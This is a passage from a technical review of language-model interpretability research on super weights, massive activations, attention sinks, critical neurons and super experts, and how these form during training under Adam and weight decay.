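| Mixtral 8x7B | layer 1 | – | MoE 1 (or 3) |

The first column combines results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues for Llama 2, Sun, Chen and colleagues for Mistral, and Oh and colleagues for the last three models. The columns agree wherever two have an entry, except for the contradiction about Mixtral in the paper by Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi. The channels also agree. Mistral 7B's super weight writes to channel 2070, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found the model's massive activations.

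The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially for the 13B and 70B models, where both measurements identify layer 3 rather than layer 1 or 2. The main weakness is that no model has entries in all three columns. Nobody has published a super weight for a model with a known cornerstone, so we have to link the two through the massive activation.

Other results fit less well. Shi, Wang and colleagues place the origin of the massive activation at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 6 in its instruction-tuned version. Those figures are hard to reconcile with layer 1 in the closely related Llama 3 8B, or with Yu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning leaves super weights in place. Shi, Wang and colleagues measured the length of the whole vector, which in this model keeps growing after the first jump, and this may explain the discrepancy. Nepal and colleagues found that Llama 3.1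 8B stops writing coherent text without layer 1, which also favours the earlier location. For Phi-3 mini, the figure from Shi, Wang and colleagues corresponds to layer 1, but the model's first super weights are in layer 2.

Qwen 2.5 7B is a more serious exception. Its step-up blocks are in layers 3 and 4, but Nepal and colleagues single out layer 1 as necessary for coherent text. The model might survive the loss of either step-up block because it still has the other. That would explain why neither is a cornerstone, but not why layer 1 is so important.

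The mechanism therefore accounts for the feed-forward cornerstones after layer 0, at least in the Llama models. Skipping FFN 1 in Llama 3 8B removes the massive activation, and this is enough to collapse the model. The mechanism doesn't account for the attention and feed-forward sublayers of layer 0, which run before the massive activation exists and are cornerstones in every model that Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi tested. These sublayers help turn the first token's vector towards the trigger, so removing one might also prevent the massive activation, but it changes the vectors of all the other tokens too. Restoring the massive activation by hand after removing a layer 0 sublayer would show how much of the damage comes from losing it.

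### What restoring the activation leaves unexplained

Yu and colleagues did this kind of restoration for the super weight in Llama-7B. They set the weight to zero, which cut the massive activation by 75%, then reset the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears. If the weight mattered only through this activation, the model should have recovered completely.

| Test | Intact | Without the super weight | Activation restored | Share of the loss recovered |
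|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81% | 19.80% | 26.60% | 31% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29% | 39.60% | 54.63% | 42% |
| HellaSwag | 56.93% | 30.68% | 56.93% | 100% |
| LAMBADA | 73.51% | 0.52% | 12.79% | 17% |
| PIQA | 78.67% | 59.90% | 67.95% | 43% |
| SciQ | 94.60% | 39.40% | 61.70% | 40% |
| WinoGrande | 70.01% | 56.12% | 70.01% | 100% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. (Their text gives the restored average as 49.94% and their table as 50.09%, which makes little difference.)

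The true figure may be lower. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande match the intact model's to the second decimal place. A copying error in the table seems more likely than a full recovery on those two tests, because the restored model still fails most of LAMBADA. On the other five tests together, it recovered 31% of what it had lost.

Perplexity recovered even less. On Wikipedia text, the restoration lowered it from 1,211 to 721, compared with 5.67 for the intact model. Because perplexity is an exponential, it is fairer to compare the logarithms, which are 7.10, 6.58 and 1.74. On that scale, the restoration undid only about a tenth of the damage.

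Removing the super weight directly changes only one channel of the sublayer's output at each token, so restoring that channel's exact original value at every token would reproduce the intact model. The damage that remained after Yu and colleagues restored the channel must therefore come from tokens where they did not restore it, unless the value they restored was wrong.

They describe the massive activation as a single number, so they presumably restored it at only one token, though other tokens may have had massive activations in the same channel. Llama 2 7B has them at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and its predecessor may well be similar. In that case, the restored model would have had one normal sink token and another with a much weaker activation, whose key and value vectors no longer matched what later layers were trained to use. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced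 all the massive activations at once in their experiment, where the averages worked perfectly.

Yu and colleagues point to ordinary tokens instead, since the super weight feeds the same channel at every position. The quadratic formula gives a rough size for this effect. Because cos² θ can't exceed 1, a massive activation of 2,557 in a model with 4,096 channels requires λ to be at least 2,557/4,096, or about 0.6. A token whose vector points in a random direction would receive about that much in the affected channel, three times the median magnitude of 0.2. This estimate is probably somewhat high because SiLU shrinks small gate values, and it uses figures from Llama 2 7B, not the original Llama-7B.

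A shift of that size in one channel out of 4,096 seems too small to leave perplexity above 700, even if it affects every token. The loss of massive activations at other tokens seems like the better explanation. Nobody appears to have tested either one. A simple test would be to remove the super weight's contribution only at ordinary tokens, then only at the tokens with massive activations, and compare the damage.

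## Groups of neurons and experts that fail together

Some models have several super weights, and removing just one might not make the model collapse. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small groups of neurons that can compensate for one another's loss. In the two models where they tested this directly, removing any one neuron did almost no harm, and the model collapsed only when the whole group was removed.

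### Ranking neurons by their response to noise

Qin and colleagues run a model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then run it 100 more times with random noise added to the token embeddings. A neuron's score is the average size of the change in its value:

score = average of |value without noise − value with noise|

They then set the highest-scoring neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, measuring perplexity each time. They stop once perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

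The noise has a standard deviation of 5, while most embedding values are far below 1, so the model effectively receives random vectors. These probably don't trigger massive activations, since in the vocabulary tests by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the few tokens that didn't trigger one mostly had embeddings that were still nearly random. If the noise removes a massive activation, the neuron that carries it gets an enormous score. This may be why most of the neurons found are in the down-projections of the first and last few layers, even though the search doesn't select for large values directly.

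"Neuron" here seems to mean one output of a weight matrix. A neuron in a down-projection would then be the amount the sublayer adds to one channel, not one of the feed-forward units defined earlier. The paper doesn't explain how a model with 72 billion parameters has more than 1.1 billion neurons. Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million feed-forward units, and its attention and feed-forward matrices have about 6.9 million outputs in total. The neuron totals implied for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-72B are each roughly 165 times the number of such outputs, so the paper may count every output once per token of some text. Three neurons out of 6.9 million would still be a tiny share.

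Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. Qin and colleagues' conference slides give a range of 3 to 10, but the search took more than 10 neurons in six of the models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the 21 models.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
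| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Phi-3 mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The abstract's figure of up to 20 orders of magnitude for the rise in perplexity is for Gemma-7B, although the same sentence mentions the 72-billion-parameter model. Guessing uniformly over Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged Gemma assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

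Removing the 45 neurons in the table does real damage to Qwen2.5-32B, but the model doesn't collapse as the Llama models do. When the search was set to stop at a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, it still hadn't stopped after 1,000 neurons.

Qin and colleagues also tested three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics (two tests), programming, factual questions and following instructions. After the removal, all three models scored zero on every benchmark.

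Random guessing would earn 25% on the four-option science test, so zero means the models no longer produced usable answers. The scoring marks incoherent text as a failure. On the programming test, it checks only whether the response contains something that looks like code, and on one of the mathematics tests, only whether the response shows signs of step-by-step working. Qin and colleagues argue that their removals are more destructive than removing a super weight, which only lowers accuracy. But the difference may come from the scoring, because most of Yu and colleagues' tests only required the model to rank given options.

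### Four neurons that can replace one another

In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four neurons that the search had found. The table gives the lowest and highest perplexity for each number of neurons removed.

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
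| any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| all four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, removing three neurons in a group of four adds at most 0.33 to the logarithm of perplexity, but removing the fourth as well adds about 11 more. Removing neurons one at a time would have missed all four.

A larger model shows the same sudden change on a single question. When asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gives "Paris" a probability of 74% with the first of its three critical neurons removed and 46% with two removed. With all three removed, the probability falls to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens are more likely.

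In the subset test, any one of the four neurons was enough to keep the model working. This is evidence against Qin and colleagues' description of the neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each one depends on the others, since losing any one would then break the model.

A likely reason comes from Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They found four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, all in column 1417 of layer 1's down-projection, so a single unit writes large values into four channels. If Qin and colleagues' four neurons are the outputs for those channels, removing three of them leaves one massive activation, which normalization makes nearly as effective as four.

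The model has 2,048 channels. As a made-up example, suppose the first token has values of 500, 400, 300 and 200 in those four channels and 0.2 in each of the other 2,044.

| Large values left | Length of the vector | Other channels after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 735 | 0.012 |
| only the 200 | 200 | 0.045 |
| none | 9 | 1.0 |

With even one large value left, the next sublayer receives the other channels at less than a twentieth of the size they would have without any. The vector does point in a different direction after three removals, which could account for the small rise in perplexity. A model whose massive activation depends on one channel has no such backup, so there a single weight can be fatal. ("How these components grow during pre-training" describes similar redundancy in Pythia.)

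Two of Qin and colleagues' other results fit this explanation less well. Zeroing the unit itself should do as much damage as zeroing all four of its outputs. But when they zeroed the ten highest-scoring neurons in the gate and up matrices, the 1B model's perplexity rose only to 73.6. Their ranking may have missed the unit, or something else may contribute to the collapse.

Scaling the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B to 50%, instead of removing them, raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09, but scaling them to 30% raised it to 2,194. Normalization doesn't explain such a sharp threshold, because a massive activation at 30% of its size should still dominate the vector. Llama-7B similarly collapsed when removing its super weight cut its massive activation to a quarter.

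Reversing the sign of the seven neurons did far less harm than zeroing them (perplexity 25.8 versus 3.9 million). A reversed massive activation still shrinks the token's other channels, but it should also reverse the key that attracts attention to the sink. If these neurons carry the massive activations, most of the collapse seems to come from the sink token's ordinary content leaking into other tokens, not from losing the sink's usual key.

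### Models that also take images

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a smaller study first posted in December 2025, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for critical neurons in two models that describe images. They removed neurons in ranked order until perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well text matches an image, was no better than chance. They used 100 test images for each of ten kinds of object.

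Removing four down-projection neurons, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, raising its perplexity from 2–3 to more than 10,000. Removing four random neurons had a negligible effect. The same four critical neurons were identified for every kind of object.

LLaVA's language model descends from Llama 2 7B, in which layer 1 writes the massive activations and layer 30 cancels them. Su, Li and colleagues list two super weights for LLaVA, both in layer 1, that write to channels 1415 and 2533, where Llama 2 7B has its massive activations. With only those two weights set to zero, LLaVA answered a question about a baseball player's number with a string of repeated fragments. So the two layer 1 neurons in Lu and colleagues' set are probably enough to cause the collapse. The two in layer 30 may be in the set only because their values are large, since Lu and colleagues ranked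 LLaVA's neurons by size alone. They acknowledge that their set may not be the smallest possible.

They also collapsed LLaVA by zeroing five outputs of its gate matrices, three of them in layer 1. This is evidence against Qin and colleagues' conclusion that only neurons in the down-projection can cause a collapse. Zeroing a unit's gate output sets the whole unit to zero, so it can no longer produce a massive activation.

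The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection neurons, depending on the kind of object. Lu and colleagues infer that it is more robust, but its language model descends from the original Llama-7B, which can collapse when a single weight is removed. They ranked InstructBLIP's neurons by size multiplied by gradient, which may have put the decisive neuron far down the list. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in their 70B models. Zeroing the known super weight in InstructBLIP would settle whether the model is more robust.

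Damage to the parts that process images had a quite different effect. After losing 17 to 30% of the neurons in its vision encoder, LLaVA could still write, but its descriptions had little to do with the image. Perplexity rose by a factor of four at most.

### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model has its own gate, up and down matrices. A small extra matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model runs only the k experts with the largest weights:

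output = sum over the k chosen experts of (weight × expert's output)

With four experts, k = 2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the model runs the first two experts and adds 0.5 times the first output to 0.3 times the second. Some models first rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and uses eight per layer for each token.

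A massive activation in such a model could be the combined work of many experts or come from just a few. Su, Li and colleagues found that it comes from a few, which they call super experts. An expert qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It sits in a layer where massive activations form.
- Its largest down-projection output is in the top 0.5% of all experts.
- That output is more than a tenth of the largest one in the model.

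| Model | Super experts | All experts | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 3 and 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 8 to 35 |

Mixtral's super expert is in the same layer as MoE 1, one of the two candidates for that model's later cornerstone. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. The super experts stayed the same across English, Chinese, mathematical and programming texts, and across the base and further-trained versions of the first three models.

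### What removing super experts does

Su, Li and colleagues removed an expert by skipping it whenever the router selected it. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6% → 42.4% | 37.8% → 9.8% | 57.3% → 24.3% |
| MMLU | 77.8% → 56.0% | 55.0% → 41.8% | 67.8% → 42.5% |
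| HellaSwag | 59.6% → 39.3% | 58.8% → 43.7% | 64.9% → 50.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 79.5% → 76.1% | 78.4% → 54.9% | 84.3% → 64.4% |
| PIQA | 79.3% → 72.5% | 80.3% → 68.3% | 82.5% → 73.1% |
| Average of nine tests | 70.2% → 55.0% | 60.3% → 43.9% | 67.8% → 49.4% |
| Average, random experts removed | 70.2% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 8.70 → 59.86 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

This damage is serious but much milder than what happens to Llama-7B without its super weight. Mixtral's perplexity less than doubles. In all three models, scores drop most on GSM8K, which is also the test that requires the longest written answers.

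Models that reason at length before answering did far worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B in its thinking mode fell from 88.0% to 1.4% on MATH500 and from 80.0% to zero on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on MATH500, from 79.3% to zero on AIME, and from 63.4% to zero on a programming test. Removing random experts from the same layers left DeepSeek-R1 at 98.0% on MATH500 and 78.7% on AIME.

Yet DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. A perplexity test always gives the model correct text to continue, but in a long solution the model has to continue from thousands of its own tokens. Su, Li and colleagues report that in nearly every MATH500 answer, the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The zero scores show that the model can no longer write a long solution, so they are only weak evidence that super experts have a special role in reasoning.

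Su, Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the loops. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, on the layer of Llama-3.2-1B that contains the four super weights. The features most closely tied to those weights responded strongly to the token that marks the end of a text. They suggest that a model without its super experts can't tell where to stop. But the features may respond to that token only because it receives massive activations, whatever its role in ending a text. Other kinds of damage, such as removing an ordinary layer from s1.1-7B, also cause loops.

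### From super experts to attention sinks

The evidence for the link to massive activations is stronger. When Su, Li and colleagues removed all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, its massive activations disappeared, and attention to the first token fell by about 90% throughout the model. The router gives these experts unusually large weights for the first token but spreads other tokens much more evenly over the experts.

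In each of the three experts they also found one super weight, and all three of these weights write to channel 940. Zeroing just the three weights made the model repeat "Wait, no, that's not" when asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25. A super expert thus seems to matter mainly because it contains a super weight. (Wesel's searches often gave a different result, as "Do the findings hold across model families?" discusses.)

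The three Qwen experts build up the massive activation one layer after another, whereas the four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B write to separate channels in the same layer. Su, Li and colleagues measured accuracy only with all three experts removed, so it isn't clear whether removing one would be enough to ruin the model.

Large outputs alone don't make an expert critical. Three experts in Qwen's last layer also produce extreme values, but removing them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. By the last layer, the massive activation has already had its effect in the earlier attention sublayers.

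Two later studies support the importance of super experts. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found the same three super experts in a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B while studying how the model labels online comments. Removing them lowered the model's score from 0.466 to 0.328, the score for leaving every answer blank.

The router sends few tokens to Qwen's super experts, so a method that removes the least-used experts can easily discard them. In their most convincing test, Aleksandrov and colleagues used a version of the model fitted to the task with a learned prompt. Removing the least-used half of the experts made every answer unreadable. When they removed equally many but spared the three super experts, the model scored 0.803, close to the intact model's 0.816.

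Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found the same problem in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing the least-used half of its experts left an average accuracy of 55.0% on nine tests, compared with 61.2% when the choice of experts also took into account how much each one's output varies. They trace the failure to the loss of one super expert.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an exception. Aleksandrov and colleagues identified two super experts in it, one in layer 6 and one in layer 17, but removing both only changed its score on the comments from 0.631 to 0.660. Each of the model's attention heads has a learned option to attend to no token, so the model may not need a massive activation to create a sink.

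## How these components grow during pre-training

Most models lack gpt-oss-20b's option to attend to no token, and they develop attention sinks and massive activations during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon et al., 2025) tracks this process in the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints from each training run. The models have no massive activations before training, but by the end the largest activation in Pythia-12B is about 3,200 times the median.

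Three things need separate explanations: why a model benefits from a sink, why only a few channels carry the large values behind it, and what determines how large those values become.

### Why a model benefits from a sink

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Gu, Pang and colleagues argue in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token absorbs this unneeded attention. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the first token's value vector is unusually short, so the attention it receives adds little to the head's output.

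They tested this by training Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave one position more than 30% of its attention on average. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token. When they gave every head an extra learned key, paired with a value vector of zeros, 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key and none had one at the first token, while the model's loss hardly changed. When they replaced the zeros with a fixed vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads had a sink at the extra key, and 26% had one at the first token. Heads therefore form sinks at positions that add little to their output. Sinks also failed to form when the attention weights no longer had to add up to one, as "Design choices that strengthen or prevent them" describes.

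In these models, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. A lower learning rate delayed them, and too little training data prevented them. Their position depended on the data. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose a different benefit. Every attention sublayer averages information from several tokens, and after many layers of averaging, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. They call this over-mixing. To measure it, they ask how much a small change to token i at the bottom of the stack can alter token j at the top, and derive an upper limit:

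sensitivity of j to i ≤ Cᴸ × sum over all paths from i to j of (product of the attention weights along the path)

L is the number of layers, and C is an upper bound on how much any one layer can magnify a change. A path consists of one token from each layer. The weights in the formula combine all the heads and account for the skip connection. The derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights.

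A path that crosses between tokens twice, with an attention weight of 0.25 each time, contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the sum. If a sink takes 80% of the attention, the other weights shrink to a fifth of their size, and the same path contributes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The effect compounds with every crossing, so deeper models should need stronger sinks.

Barbero and colleagues found that attention sinks are more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that give the start-of-text token more than 80% of their attention is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer texts.

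In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further to other tokens when the start-of-text token was left out. But leaving it out can do other damage too. In a small model trained with this token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

The result for text length doesn't specifically support over-mixing, because a longer text also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any given head. The two accounts are compatible, since over-mixing is about the effect of many heads on the whole stack and the other account is about a single head. In an example from Barbero and colleagues that fits both, a head in Gemma's first layer responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token, whose value vector is very short.

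Neither account explains why the activations have to be so large, since normalization makes a value of a few hundred nearly as effective as one of 2,600.

### How gradients accumulate at the sink

Normalization hides the length of a token's vector in the forward pass. But Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the length matters in the backward pass, when training passes gradients from the loss down through every layer.

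A head's output at token t is the weighted average y_t = Σ a_ts v_s, where a_ts is the attention that t gives to token s, and v_s is the value vector of s. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t, the gradient that reaches v_s is

gradient at v_s = Σ a_ts g_t

where the sum runs over s and all later tokens. Attention therefore sends gradients back along the same routes by which it brought information forward, and a token that receives attention from the whole text also receives gradients from the whole text.

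How much they add up to depends on how well they agree. Suppose each g_t consists of a shared part μ and random noise. Let M be the sum of the attention weights that s receives and S the sum of their squares. Chen and colleagues prove that

M²|μ|² ≤ average of |gradient at v_s|² ≤ M²|μ|² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

where σ² limits the size of the noise and ρ limits how strongly the noise at different tokens is correlated. If 2,000 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5, M is 1,000 and S is 500. The shared part then grows a thousandfold, whereas uncorrelated noise grows only by a factor of √500, or about 22.

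Chen and colleagues measured this concentration in models they trained and in four released ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors.

The gradient then passes back through the normalization step, which turns x into γx/rms(x). Here γ stands for the learned scales, and rms(x), the root mean square, is the length of x divided by the square root of the number of channels. A small change in x changes the output by at most γ_max/rms(x) times as much, where γ_max is the largest learned scale. The same factor limits the gradient on its way back:

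|gradient at x| ≤ (γ_max / rms(x)) × |gradient at the output|

In Llama 2 7B, the first token's activation vector has a length of about 3,044 over 4,096 channels, or an rms of 48. Values at ordinary tokens are typically around 0.2, and their rms is more than a hundred times smaller. The massive activation therefore weakens the gradient at the first token by about as much as the sink strengthens it. Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations regulate gradients and help keep training stable.

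If that is right, weakening the gradient in some other way should make massive activations smaller. They tested this with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by

|v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. If |v|² is a ninth of C, the factor is 0.1. The vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, and so does the gradient passing back through it, except along the direction of v itself, where it shrinks to 28%. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged. Sink tokens have short ones, so V-scale mainly affects them.

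In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's activations became much smaller. V-scale also shortens value vectors during the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a control model in which V-scale changed only the gradients. Massive activations shrank similarly in that model.

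The control makes this the strongest evidence for any of the three accounts, because it changes the proposed cause without changing the forward calculation. But gradient descent lowers the loss and doesn't directly favor small gradients, so we still don't know how training produces large activations. The bound also sets no upper limit on the activations. Chen and colleagues trained only Llama-like models of up to a billion parameters, and they don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer.

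*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a consistent result for gated attention, in which a learned factor can turn down a head's output. In Pythia-410M, the gate reduced attention sinks, first-token gradients and massive activations together, so this result can't show which one drives the others.

### Why only a few channels carry the large values

The gradient bound depends on the length of the whole vector, so thousands of moderately large channels could give the same bound as one enormous channel. The basic design of the residual stream doesn't favour individual channels either. If we rotate the stream so that the values (1000, 0) in two channels become (707, 707), and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, neither channel stands out, but the model computes exactly what it did before, apart from the effect of the learned scales in the normalization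 steps. In a stream of 4,096 channels, a random rotation would spread a single value of 2,600 across all the channels, with a typical magnitude of about 41 in each.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated which part of the model or its training singles out particular channels. They used a model with 200 million parameters and counted values above 6, which are much milder than massive activations. A typical layer had such values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 channels.

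One possible cause of the outliers was the learned scales in the normalization step. Elhage and colleagues replaced them with a single scale for all channels, and the outliers remained. Another was rounding error, since computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely. But rotating the finished model, which mixes its channels, barely changed its loss, so its calculations don't rely on keeping large values in separate channels.

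They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers moved from the stream's channels to the rotated coordinates the layers use for their calculations. When every reading and writing step had its own rotation, only slight outliers formed. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a model doesn't need outliers of this kind. They seem to be a side effect of training that arises when all the layers share one set of coordinates.

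That points to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

In the simplest case, each weight moves by one unit in the direction of its gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) then gives a step of (1, 0). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), but the step becomes (1, 1), which is 41% longer. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general point that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same network as without the rotation, while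 Adam produces a different one.

This shows that Adam treats channels as special directions, but it doesn't explain why a few of them become so large. Elhage and colleagues blame Adam only tentatively because they had not trained a model with another optimizer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites stronger support from Park and colleagues, who used a different optimizer to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers.

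Which channels become large seems to depend mostly on chance. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model twice, changing only the random seed, and compared three runs of Pythia-410m. The table lists the three largest channels at the sink token, in numerical order.

| Model | Run | Largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| 51M model | seed 1337 | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51M model | seed 2024 | 114, 263, 399 |
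| Pythia-410m | default | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | seed 1 | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia-410m | seed 2 | 216, 424, 584 |

The three Pythia runs have no large channel in common. Both runs of the 51M model include channel 399. If each run picked three of the 512 channels at random, the two would share a channel less than 2% of the time. The choice may therefore not be completely random, though one shared channel is weak evidence. The number of large channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also varied between runs. The super weights of Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which have nearly the same design, also write to different channels, though their training data differed too.

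Within a run, the channels that will end up largest emerge early. In Pythia-410m, the final top three are already the three largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000, while the fourth-largest at that point later collapses. In the 51M model, the largest channel changes from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remains the largest from about step 5,000. McClendon and colleagues could not find out why some large channels stay large and others shrink.

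A channel can become very large without disrupting the rest of the model if later layers hardly use it. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three Llama-style models and a Qwen3 model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. The query, value, gate and up matrices respond unusually weakly to the channels with massive activations, yet the attention and feed-forward sublayers keep adding to those channels. The key matrices respond almost normally, which fits the earlier explanation that a massive activation attracts attention by giving its token a fixed key.

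In training checkpoints, this weak response developed before the feed-forward sublayers started to amplify the channels. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained versions of the 1.28B model in which the value matrix had to respond to every channel. The massive activations became smaller but did not disappear, and other matrices responded to them more weakly instead.

### What determines their size

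Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues described the growth of massive activations with a formula. For each of the 188 layers in nine Pythia models, they divided the largest activation by the median and fitted the curve

ratio at step t = A e^(−κx) log x + K, where x = τt + t₀

The parameter A sets the height of the curve, κ sets how soon the rise reverses, and K sets the level the curve finally approaches. The other two parameters, τ and t₀, stretch and shift the time axis. When κ is close to zero, the ratio keeps rising, but ever more slowly. This happened in the middle layers, where the ratio was still rising at the end of training. When κ is larger, the ratio peaks and then declines. This happened in the first one to three layers and the last one or two, usually within the first 60,000 steps.

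The curve accounts for 98.4% of the variation on average, but a close fit is easier to get when each layer has its own five adjustable numbers and the data are smooth. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose the formula for its shape and have no theory that leads to it. They could predict K fairly well from a model's dimensions and the layer's position (R² of 0.85), but not τ (0.06).

The ratio can also be misleading because the median changes too. In one layer of the 51M model, McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio climb steadily to about 400. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median shrank faster.

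Their own explanation centres on weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. They took a checkpoint of the 51M model from near the peak and continued training it for 8,000 steps, with and without weight decay, on the same data in the same order. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined as usual. Weight decay therefore causes the downturn in the general level of activations. The evidence that it also makes the massive activation decline is weaker, because at a constant learning rate that activation only levelled off.

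They also trained with four decay coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a smaller size. The peak size was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the decay coefficient, so doubling the decay lowers the peak by about 29%. With no decay, the activation had not peaked by the end of the run.

The explanation they offer is a balance between growth and decay. Let w be all the weights that write to the channel. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, updates them by

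w → w − η(u + λw)

where η is the learning rate and u is the gradient after Adam's scaling. Squaring the length of both sides gives

new |w|² = |w|² − 2η(w·u + λ|w|²) + terms in η²

The learning rate is small, so McClendon and colleagues drop the terms in η². If we define G = −(w·u)/|w|², which measures how strongly training pushes the weights to grow, what remains is

change in |w|² ≈ 2η|w|²(G − λ)

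The weights grow while G is greater than λ and stop growing when the two are equal. To get from there to the size of the activation, they make two assumptions. One is that the activation's size m is proportional to |w|. The other is that the push along w, which is |w|G, follows a power law c·m^q. At the peak, |w|G equals λ|w|, so c·m^q is proportional to λm, and therefore

peak size ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q))

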